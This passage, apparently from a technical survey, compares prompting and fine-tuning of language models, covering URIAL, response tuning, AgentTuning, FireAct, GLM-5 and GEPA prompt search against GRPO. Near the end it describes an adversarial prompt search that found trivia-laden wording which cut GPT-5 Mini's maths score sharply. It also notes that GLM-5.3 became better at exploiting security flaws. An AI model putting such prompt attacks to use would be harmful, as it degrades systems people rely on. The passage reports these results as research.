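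Zhao and colleagues added more examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality question-and-answer pairs, but scores on first answers stopped rising somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Selecting examples worked better than adding more. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best one, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fourth example raised the first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, about two-thirds of the way to the tuned model's score. However, the search used MT-Bench questions to pick the examples, and the gains were smaller and less consistent on a separate benchmark.

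The second answers were poor partly because URIAL's examples all stop after one reply. Rewriting the examples as two-turn conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three two-turn conversations based on SkillMix, marked off as a separate group, raised it to 6.71, still a full point below the tuned version. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its conversations.

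Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples. On Mistral's model, the two methods produced first answers of nearly equal quality with up to about 50 examples, after which only tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting produced better first answers with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted result. On both models, tuning improved second answers, even though every training example had only one turn. Extra examples in the prompt made second answers worse than the base model's.

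A developer who has twenty good examples and needs the model to answer only single questions may do better to put the examples in the prompt than to train on them. Training is better when conversations are longer or there are thousands of examples.

### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little a model needs to learn from tuning. They trained a model on 1,030 good answers from the LIMA dataset with the usual supervised loss, but replaced every instruction with an empty string. They call this method response tuning.

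They then compared this model with one tuned on the same dataset in the usual way. Another language model judged the responses, and they corrected the win rates for length. Equal models would each win 50% of the time. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time against the conventionally tuned model, and the base model won 2.4%. With OLMo-7B, a forerunner of Olmo 3, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

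Since the training data never linked a question to its answer, the model must have learned to connect them in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability a model gave to the right answer to an instruction with the probability it gave to a good answer to a different instruction. Base Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, similar to 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. However, the base model gave even more probability to text that was not an answer, such as another question. A model can also pass this test by matching topics, so the result does not prove that the base model could have written a correct answer.

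Zhao and colleagues found something similar when prompting Llama-3.1-8B. Six example answers without their questions raised its first-answer score from 6.25 to 6.98, and including the questions raised it to 7.81. Pairing the same answers with the wrong questions lowered it to 2.13. Kung and Peng's misleading examples did little harm, but their inputs also included definitions.

Training partly worked even when the answers were of the wrong kind. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training on school maths problems, and it still wrote fairly normal replies to unrelated requests. But training on chess games produced a model that answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues reached 24.4% without any training by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop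 as an answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The rule against repetition resembles the repetition penalty in Lin and colleagues' settings, which may be one reason why a base model did so well without examples in their tests.

These results strongly support the part of the hypothesis about style and the link between questions and answers. They are weaker evidence that tuning adds no ability. The comparison model had 7 billion parameters and was tuned only on the LIMA examples, so 43.3% means the prompted model nearly matched a modest assistant. The judging was also based on overall preference, so a fluent but wrong answer could win.

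### Whether tuning adds ability

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, show that a judge's preferences can be a badly misleading measure of accuracy. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. A GPT-4o judge nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time.

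They also sorted the mistakes of models trained on different amounts of maths data by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Across maths, coding and other tasks, accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

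C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program may contain training data, a small set of new weights or a prompt. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For some tasks and models, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached strong scores with programs of 151 kilobytes.

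On this definition, steady gains from more maths examples don't contradict the hypothesis, because several thousand worked solutions are still only a few megabytes of text. Pretraining alone made high scores reachable, but reaching the base model's best scores could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developer's own tuning, much shorter programs reached the same scores. The definition makes the disagreement measurable, but it doesn't settle how short a program must be to count as superficial.

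Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared the tasks that instruction-tuned models and prompted base models can solve, counting a task as solved if the model does clearly better than chance. They tuned Llama-2 and Mistral base models on 37 of FLAN's datasets, and gave the untuned versions solved examples in the prompt. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated. On tasks from BigBench, a collection unrelated to the training data, the prompted base models could solve every task that the tuned models solved.

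That is the best evidence here for the ability claim, but the test was narrow. The models had at most 13 billion weights, the tuning was supervised and used older research datasets, and only six tasks came from BigBench. A model also counted as solving a task if it did better than chance, so two models could both solve a task even when one was right far more often than the other.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to reasoning that developers usually credit to reinforcement learning. The researchers fixed only the first two tokens of the base Olmo-3-7B's answers, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 75%. That training had made the same opening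 much more probable, and after the first two tokens the two models' predictions were nearly the same. This looks like the pattern Lin and colleagues saw in ordinary answers, where the largest changes came at the start.

Reinforcement learning here seems to have selected an ability that the base model already had. That ability came partly from midtraining, not only from pretraining on ordinary text. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the reasoning examples written by other models begin with "Okay". To test the connection, Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of midtraining with "okay" replaced by "chicken". Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. The cue works because training had tied it to worked reasoning, and other developers use much the same material for tuning.

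The same doubt applies to other recent base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that Llama and Mistral base models may have been trained on other models' output, and treats an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, as a cleaner example. Hewitt and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data, and their results held. A successful prompt on a model like Olmo 3 shows that the task did not require the final tuning stages, but not whether it required any instruction data.

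### Reliability

A prompted base model can give an excellent answer and still make a poor assistant. The clearest evidence is in Zhao and colleagues' results, where second answers were weak and random sampling worked badly. Tuning on a few examples does not guarantee reliability either. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

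Tuning also changes how well a model uses its prompt. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had models separate advertisements for illegal goods and services from harmless text. Each prompt included 32 labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the item being classified. The tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all did better than the base versions given the same number of examples. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the tuned models sticking more closely to the permitted labels. The result comes from a single classification task, but it is consistent with InstructGPT's stronger response to instructions in its prompt.

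They then compared prompting the tuned Mistral with training it further by LoRA. With 200 examples in the prompt, the model scored 0.943 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The best LoRA version, trained on 4,480 examples, scored 0.952. The researchers say LoRA needed more than 22 times as much labelled data. That probably overstates the difference, because the prompt's examples were picked afresh for each item, apparently from the full training set, all of which had to be labelled. Still, the result shows that prompting can nearly match further training once a model has been instruction-tuned.

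Lin and colleagues named coding, mathematics and interactive agents as areas where URIAL probably should not replace tuning. Agents are the hardest case for a method that works most of the time, because they must get many steps right in a row. If a model chooses a valid action with probability 0.95 at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes twenty steps without an error only 36% of the time.

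## AgentTuning and training on records of agents at work

In 2023, open models could hold a conversation but performed poorly as agents. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Given one worked example, it solved 6% of the games, while GPT-4 solved 78%. Llama 2 chat had already been through instruction tuning, so ordinary tuning plus a prompt was not enough. Zeng and colleagues trained the model further on records of GPT-4 doing agent tasks.

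### From 35,341 instructions to 1,866 trajectories

Zeng and colleagues' training set, AgentInstruct, covers six tasks: ALFWorld, shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), navigating websites (Mind2Web), querying a knowledge graph, giving commands to an operating system, and working with a database. Four of these already had training instructions. For the operating system, GPT-4 made up each request, along with a reference solution and a script to check the result, and a second copy of GPT-4 then tried to carry out the request. Most of the database instructions came from an existing collection of questions. In all, they had 35,341 instructions.

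Zeng and colleagues turned these tasks into trajectories mainly by prompting. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and one successful example, and it then worked in the ReAct loop, writing a thought before each action. They used GPT-3.5 for part of Mind2Web to save money. For some database questions, they took the actions from the reference answer and had GPT-4 add only the thoughts.

Each attempt earned a reward between 0 and 1, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those with a reward of 1, or complete success. On Mind2Web, where success was rare, they accepted rewards of at least two-thirds. This left 1,866 trajectories, or 5.3% of the instructions. Much of the loss came from Mind2Web, where only 122 trajectories were kept from 23,378 instructions. Across the other five tasks, about 15% were kept. Despite the lost data, filtering helped. A 7-billion-weight model trained on unfiltered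 attempts scored about 30% lower on both familiar and new tasks than one trained on filtered attempts.

Zeng and colleagues mixed the trajectories with about 60,000 ordinary conversations that people had had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss is

J(θ) = −η · E_agent[log p_θ(y | x)] − (1 − η) · E_general[log p_θ(y | x)]

where x is the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and y is the model's next output. The first average runs over the agent data and the second over the conversations. The paper calls J a loss to minimise but leaves out the minus signs.

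Zeng and colleagues set η, the weight on agent data, to 0.2. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the smallest model and kept the one that did best on the held-out tasks. Those tasks therefore influenced the training, even though they were not in the training data.

### AgentLM against prompted models

The tuned models, called AgentLM, have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues tested them on the six training tasks and on six held-out ones, including science experiments in a text game and small jobs in a web browser. Typical scores differ greatly between tasks, so to get each model's overall score, they divided its score on each task by the average for that task across the models, then averaged the results. An overall score of 1 is about average for the group.

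| Test | Llama 2 chat 70B | AgentLM-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 | 78.0 |
| WebShop | 1.5 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 58.6 |
| Operating system | 9.0 | 21.5 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| All six training tasks | 0.27 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 2.75 |
| MiniWoB++, browser jobs (held out) | 0.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| HotpotQA (held out) | 37.5 | 41.6 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| All six held-out tasks | 0.51 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 2.13 |
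| General abilities | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.53 |

This comparison also tests prompting, because the untuned chat models were given instructions and, on most tasks, one to three worked examples. This kind of prompt worked on GPT-4 but did almost nothing for Llama 2 until it was trained. The smaller PaLM models in the ReAct experiments had needed training for the same reason.

AgentLM-70B beat GPT-4 on ALFWorld by only four games out of 50, so its lead is not reliable. Its improvement over Llama 2 is far too large to be due to chance. The general abilities score, which combines knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation, barely changed for the model with 70 billion weights, where a gain in mathematics offset small losses in knowledge and programming. The score fell by 7% for the model with 13 billion weights.

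More than a third of the 70-billion-parameter model's gain on held-out tasks came from MiniWoB++. Before tuning, it scored 0.7 there, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 19.6. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at clicking buttons, so it was probably failing for a superficial reason, such as writing its commands in the wrong form.

### How much the agent data contributed

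Zeng and colleagues also trained models on each half of the mixture separately. The table shows overall scores on the held-out tasks.

| Model size | Untuned | Agent data only | Conversations only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 70 billion | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

At the two smaller sizes, nearly all of the improvement on new tasks came from ordinary conversations rather than agent data, even though Llama 2 chat had already had plenty of instruction tuning. The mixture's lead of 0.03 at 7 billion weights could easily be chance, because Zeng and colleagues picked the best of eleven values of η on these same tasks. Tuning on agent data alone made the small models much worse.

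Only the 70-billion-parameter model clearly gained from combining conversations with agent trajectories. Training on conversations raised its score from 0.51 to 0.98, and adding the trajectories raised it to 1.40, so the agent data accounts for a little under half of the total gain. Zeng and colleagues suggest that generalizing from agent data may require a model of a certain size. But they tested only three sizes, and a larger or more varied set of trajectories might have helped the smaller models too.

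The agent data was essential for performance on the training tasks at every model size. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 after training on conversations alone, 1.34 after training on agent data alone and 1.96 after training on the mixture. A developer who knows exactly which tasks an agent will face can therefore expect much more from this kind of training than one who wants a general agent.

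### Skill or format

Zeng and colleagues sorted the failures on three of the training tasks to find out what had changed. Llama 2 often made elementary mistakes, such as repeating itself or giving invalid commands. In one ALFWorld game, it kept trying the same action. On a knowledge graph question, it responded to an error message by telling the user to write the missing function. AgentLM made far fewer of these mistakes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 probably already had the necessary abilities and that training activated them, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

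The scores partly support this. The biggest gain was on ALFWorld, where every action comes from a fixed set of commands. On the operating system tasks, the agent has to write its own commands, and AgentLM-70B still did much worse than GPT-4. A more direct test would restrict the untuned model to valid actions, as Kung and Peng did with the labels for T0.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs*, compared several training sets on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Training on Alpaca, a set of general requests and answers, raised the model's WebShop score from 0 to 31.1, close to the 32.6 it reached with AgentTuning's data. The two training sets tied on the operating system tasks, apparently at 4 tasks out of 26. But on databases, the model scored only 3.3 with Alpaca and 38.3 with AgentTuning's data. General instructions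 were enough to make the model usable on some tasks, but on databases it needed examples of the work itself, or at least of the format the benchmark required.

The models may also have learned skills tied to particular prompts. Zeng and colleagues report 84% for AgentLM-7B on ALFWorld. *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 71% for the same model, and *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives 63%. In the tests by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, it solved between 0 and 5%, depending on the prompting method. Differences in the prompt or in how the software read the model's commands seem more likely to explain these results than different test games, which cannot plausibly account for so wide a gap. A model that had learned the task in general should have coped better with those differences in prompts and software.

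Prompting methods also affected models differently in these tests. OpenChat, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, averaged 0.3 on three tasks with a plain prompt, 12.9 with ReAct, and 14.9 when the prompt also had it split up tasks and retry failed attempts. AgentLM-7B scored highest with the plain prompt, at 20.9, and fell to 13.5 with ReAct. It had already learned to write thoughts before acting, and the added instructions probably interfered. A developer who tunes an agent may also have to rewrite the prompt.

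### FireAct and the cost of examples in the prompt

AgentLM still had worked examples in its prompt on most tasks. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained models to work without such examples. They collected 500 successful trajectories of GPT-4 answering HotpotQA questions with a Google search tool, and used them to tune several smaller models. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 14.8% with a ReAct prompt to 26.2% after tuning. GPT-3.5's rose from 31.4% to 39.2%, a little below the 42.0% GPT-4 reached with a ReAct prompt.

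Most of these runs used LoRA. Updating all the weights of Llama-2-7B gave 30.2%, four points better than LoRA, but needed four data-centre GPUs instead of one consumer card.

The tuned GPT-3.5 answered a question in 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.0 seconds for the prompted version, because it did not process the examples at every step. OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for a tuned model, but the shorter context still made each question slightly cheaper, at 0.22 cents instead of 0.26.

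Tuning also made the agent better able to cope when its search tool failed. When the tool returned "None" half the time, the prompted model's accuracy fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, and the tuned model's from 39.2% to 33.6%. Random search results lowered the prompted model's accuracy by about as much but hardly affected the tuned model. Chen, Shu and colleagues suggest that the training trajectories already contained useless search results and GPT-4's ways of getting past them, whereas a prompt with a few examples has room for little of this.

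The gains carried over unevenly to new questions. On Bamboogle, a test with the same style of question as HotpotQA, the tuned model scored 44.0% and the prompted one 40.8%, a difference of four questions out of 125. Training on HotpotQA hardly helped with yes/no or multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added such questions to the training data, the best tuned agent scored 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, still below the 68.6% that GPT-3.5 scored with a plain prompt and no tools. Many MMLU questions probably need no search, but an agent trained to search may do so anyway.

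FireAct recommends prompting while exploring a new task and tuning once the task is known and there is enough data. The number of trajectories needed varied with the model. GPT-3.5 reached about 35% after training on only 100, while the Llama models could not learn the ReAct format from 200.

### More trajectories, or fewer steps

AgentTuning and FireAct both relied on tasks that GPT-4 could already solve. Song and colleagues point out that discarding GPT-4's failures also discards the harder tasks, so the training set is easier than the work the agent will face. They instead started with a correct sequence of actions, which they obtained by converting an official solution, searching through a game with access to its source code, or showing GPT-4 its failed attempt with the right answer and having it try again. They then usually had GPT-3.5 write a thought to explain each action. This produced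 51,287 trajectories across 16 tasks.

Training on this data raised the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model's average on five held-out tasks from 5.5 to 29.5, and the 13-billion-weight model's from 15.7 to 35.5. AgentLM scored 21.9 and 23.3 at these sizes, and GPT-3.5 scored 41.3. Vicuna-13B, a Llama model tuned only on conversations and not on agent trajectories, scored 25.6. This was higher than AgentLM-13B's score, consistent with AgentTuning's own finding at that size. At 7 billion weights, AgentLM scored higher than Vicuna.

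The mixture was almost the reverse of AgentTuning's, with 80% agent data, 10% conversations and 10% code. A larger share of conversations made performance on held-out tasks much worse. Song and colleagues also found that training on agent data alone improved performance on held-out tasks, contrary to Zeng and colleagues' finding. The most likely reason is variety, because a model cannot do well on 16 tasks by memorising the habits of six. Mixing in conversations still protected abilities that the agent training did not use, as mixing in other text had done in InstructGPT. Without the conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 48.3 to 23.1, which is no better than guessing. With them, it stayed at 47.7.

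The written thoughts mattered mainly for new tasks. When the researchers removed them from the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on familiar tasks barely changed, from 41.6 to 41.2, while its score on new tasks fell from 29.5 to 22.8. Two newer models showed the same pattern with smaller drops. GPT-3.5 often wrote the thoughts after the actions had been taken, so those thoughts cannot have been the original reasons for the actions. They still helped the models apply what they had learned to new tasks, which is hard to explain if the models had learned only the format of commands.

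Gains on held-out tasks flattened as the number of trajectories approached 50,000, especially for the 13-billion-parameter model. The stronger Mistral and Llama 3 models also gained less than Llama 2, perhaps because their earlier training had already covered some of the same things.

Chen, Li and colleagues instead trained on fewer steps. They used GPT-4o to select at most 30% of the steps in each expert trajectory as critical, such as making a plan, noticing a key fact, taking a decisive action or correcting a mistake. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on whole trajectories but computed the loss only on the critical steps. They also compared several ways of choosing the steps.

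| Steps that count in the loss | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30% critical | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30% random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% non-critical | 56.2 | 29.9 |

Choosing the critical steps clearly helped on familiar tasks. On held-out tasks, choosing steps at random did almost as well, so the small improvement over training on all steps may come from imitating the expert less closely. With only four held-out environments, a two-point difference between averages means little. Still, the poor result for non-critical steps suggests that GPT-4o's choices carried some information.

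Chen, Li and colleagues started the untuned model just after critical steps to check that it could already handle the others. Its success in a maze game rose from 18% to 44%. Part of that rise would have happened with any later starting point, because an agent that starts partway through has less left to do.

On the same held-out tasks, AgentTuning improved Llama 2's score from 0.5 to 10.5 with AgentLM-7B, but the newer, untuned Llama 3.1 chat model scored 27.2 with only a prompt.

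### Reinforcement learning in working environments

All these methods train a model to imitate examples, most of which came from GPT-4. With reinforcement learning, a model can surpass those examples if a program can check the result. A typical training environment is a copy of a software project with a bug to fix.

Zhipu, now known internationally as Z.ai, has made agent tuning a large part of its training. Its open-weight model GLM-4.5 learned agent work from its own filtered attempts and from rewards for final results. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes a longer training process for GLM-4.5's successor, which has 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active for any one token.

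Agent training now starts before instruction tuning. During midtraining, GLM-5 is trained on about 10 million reported software problems, each paired with the code changes made in response, and on synthetic agent trajectories. Midtraining also extends its context window to 200,000 tokens. So the base model, like Olmo 3's, has already had some preparation.

The supervised stage still mixes general conversation, reasoning and agent trajectories, as AgentTuning did. But where Zeng and colleagues kept only successful trajectories, the GLM-5 Team keep faulty steps in the trajectory and exclude them from the loss. Suppose the refund shop's agent looks up the wrong order, notices the mistake and looks up the right one. The model reads the first lookup but trains only on the recovery, so it can learn to correct errors without learning to make them. It also learns to think before every tool call,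 a practice that dates from ReAct, and in coding work it keeps its earlier thoughts in the context instead of redoing the reasoning.

Three rounds of reinforcement learning follow, for reasoning, agent work and general conversation. The reasoning round uses a version of GRPO, a group-based method. For the agent round, the team built more than 10,000 environments from real software engineering, and added command-line tasks and multi-step searches. Some attempts take much longer than others, so the team ran the attempts and the training separately to keep GPUs from standing idle while the slowest finished. An attempt may have started with slightly older weights than the ones being updated, so the training limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed too much since then.

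Each round can erode what an earlier one taught. The last stage repairs this by on-policy distillation, with earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers. The current model answers prompts from an earlier stage, and each token yₜ in its answer gets the score

Aₜ = log[ p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is about −0.69 and training makes the token less likely. The method needs no reference answers because the teacher, an earlier model, scores every token.

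GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. GLM-4.7 had scored 42, and no open-weight model had reached 50 before. Hugging Face's overview of the release, *GLM-5*, reports that the model solved 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In a simulation of running a vending machine business for a year, it finished with $4,432, the most of any open model tested. For comparison, AgentLM-70B had completed under 4% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on realistic websites. But GLM-5 is twice the size of GLM-4.5 and had more pretraining, so these scores do not measure what its agent training added.

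GLM-5.3, a later release from the same company, gives a cleaner comparison because it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that by June 2026 GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training after the base model. GLM-5.3 did 50% better than GLM-5.2 on the company's own coding benchmark. Z.ai had widened its training environments to include tasks that, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research, "look less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work".

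The training also made GLM-5.3 better at exploiting security flaws. The model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of this ability, which Z.ai writes grew faster than it expected. Skill at long programming tasks evidently transfers to attacking programs.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, with vision and a million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). That window leaves far more room for instructions and examples than Llama 2 had. The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 compares more training with less, and a better prompt alone might have closed some of the gap.

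## Automatic prompt search against reinforcement learning in the GEPA experiments

People wrote most of the prompts in the comparisons so far by hand, usually quickly. The InstructGPT prompt took about two hours to write, while the tuned model learned from tens of thousands of examples. Automatic prompt optimization narrows this gap in effort. A program proposes new wordings, tests them on examples and keeps the ones that score well, without changing the model's weights.

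*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares an automatic prompt search method, also called GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), with reinforcement learning on six tasks. GEPA scored higher on five of them with about a sixth as many attempts. But the two methods received different information, which makes it harder to say why GEPA scored higher.

### Learning from scores and from written feedback

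GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used version of the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier. If attempt i at a task earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the attempt's probability.

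Suppose the refund shop's agent tries one case twelve times and three attempts succeed, each earning a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. A failed attempt that skipped the manager gets the same −0.58 as one that looked up the wrong order. If all twelve attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

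GEPA starts with a pool containing only the developer's first prompt. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on three training examples. It then gives a language model the prompt, the full records of the runs, the scores and any written feedback from the scoring program. The language model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same three examples, and if the score improves, it adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. The search takes place before deployment, whereas some agents keep notes as they work.

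GEPA chooses the next prompt to build on from those that score highest on at least one validation example. It drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every example, then picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that score highest on more examples. In the refund shop, one prompt might handle most cases well, while a weaker one is the only prompt that makes the agent wait for the manager. A search that always started from the prompt with the best average would probably lose that behaviour. On four of the tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the best prompt so far raised it by 6.1.

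### One round of the search

The HotpotQA system searches Wikipedia with the question itself, summarises the results, and then writes a second query. The starting prompt for this last step was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

Suppose a question needs the population of an archipelago, and the first search finds only an article about a small parish there. With so little instruction, the model may just reword the question, so the second search returns much the same articles. The scoring program lists the relevant articles that the system has not found. From a few such failures, the language model can infer a general rule. One evolved prompt includes the instruction "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" and advice to search for the wider region when the summary covers only a parish.

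Prompt search can produce large improvements early. In the PUPA task, the model rewrites private requests so that an outside model can help without seeing personal details. The first revision on the path to the best prompt raised the validation score from 82.3 to 91.0. Later prompts were longer and improved the score much less. One of them included a person's name, apparently from a training request, as an example of what to remove.

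### Task-by-task results

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. The same model did the tasks and rewrote the prompts.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merging | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions across articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, exact constraints on answers | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 | 3,593 |
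| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, private requests | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math, mixed mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 52.40 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, about six times GEPA's average. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. The counts otherwise favor GRPO, because they exclude its validation rollouts but include GEPA's, which make up most of GEPA's total.

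Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from two tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, which contribute 32.7 of the 35.3 points in the sum of the six score differences. Both tasks require the system to find articles, and the written feedback lists the ones it missed. On IFBench and LiveBench-Math, the methods were less than 3 points apart.

GRPO won on AIME by 6 points, but the test has only 30 problems. The model attempted each one five times, so the lead amounts to nine more correct answers out of 150 attempts.

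The merging variant combines prompts from two lines of the search that improved different steps of the system. On IFBench, it scored 8.7 points below the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it merged at the wrong time because they used the same settings for both models. On the other model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, merging gave the best average, 66.4 compared with 65.2 for ordinary GEPA.

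They also tested MIPROv2, an established prompt optimizer that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. It averaged 47.8 on Qwen3 8B, a little below GRPO, and its prompts were up to nine times as long as GEPA's. In earlier research, worked examples had often beaten rewritten instructions. Agrawal and colleagues think this has reversed because newer models follow instructions better.

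### Moving a prompt to another model

Unlike a LoRA correction, which fits only the model it was trained on, a prompt can be used with any model. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B, without changing them. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, a larger gain than MIPROv2 achieved by optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38.0 to 65.7. The rules in those prompts describe the task, for example what a second search is for, so it makes sense that they also help other models.

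Prompt search can also find harmful wording. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward so that GEPA searched for text that lowered scores on older AIME problems while leaving the task intact. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the ordinary instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10% with this prompt.

The trivia probably did not make the model much worse at mathematics. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of a number, so they would have scored zero even if the reasoning was right. Still, a developer who looked only at the prompt would have had little reason to expect this.

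### The disadvantages of the GRPO runs

GEPA received text feedback on which articles the search had missed, which constraints an answer had broken and how a privacy score divided into its parts, while GRPO received one number per attempt. Giving GEPA this feedback was reasonable because learning from text is its central idea, but the results cannot separate the benefit of the feedback from the benefit of changing the prompt instead of the weights. Training can use such feedback too. AgentBank, for example, trained models on attempts that GPT-4 had corrected.

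The starting prompts may also have handicapped GRPO. They barely described the task, so GRPO apparently had to learn from scores alone that a second query should target new information. A developer would normally put that instruction in the prompt before training.

The training was modest. Each of the 500 steps used only four problems, with twelve attempts at each, and Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA instead of tuning every weight. To check whether LoRA explained GEPA's lead, they also tuned all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches, and the lead was about as large as before. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but it covers one task and does not show what longer training would have achieved.

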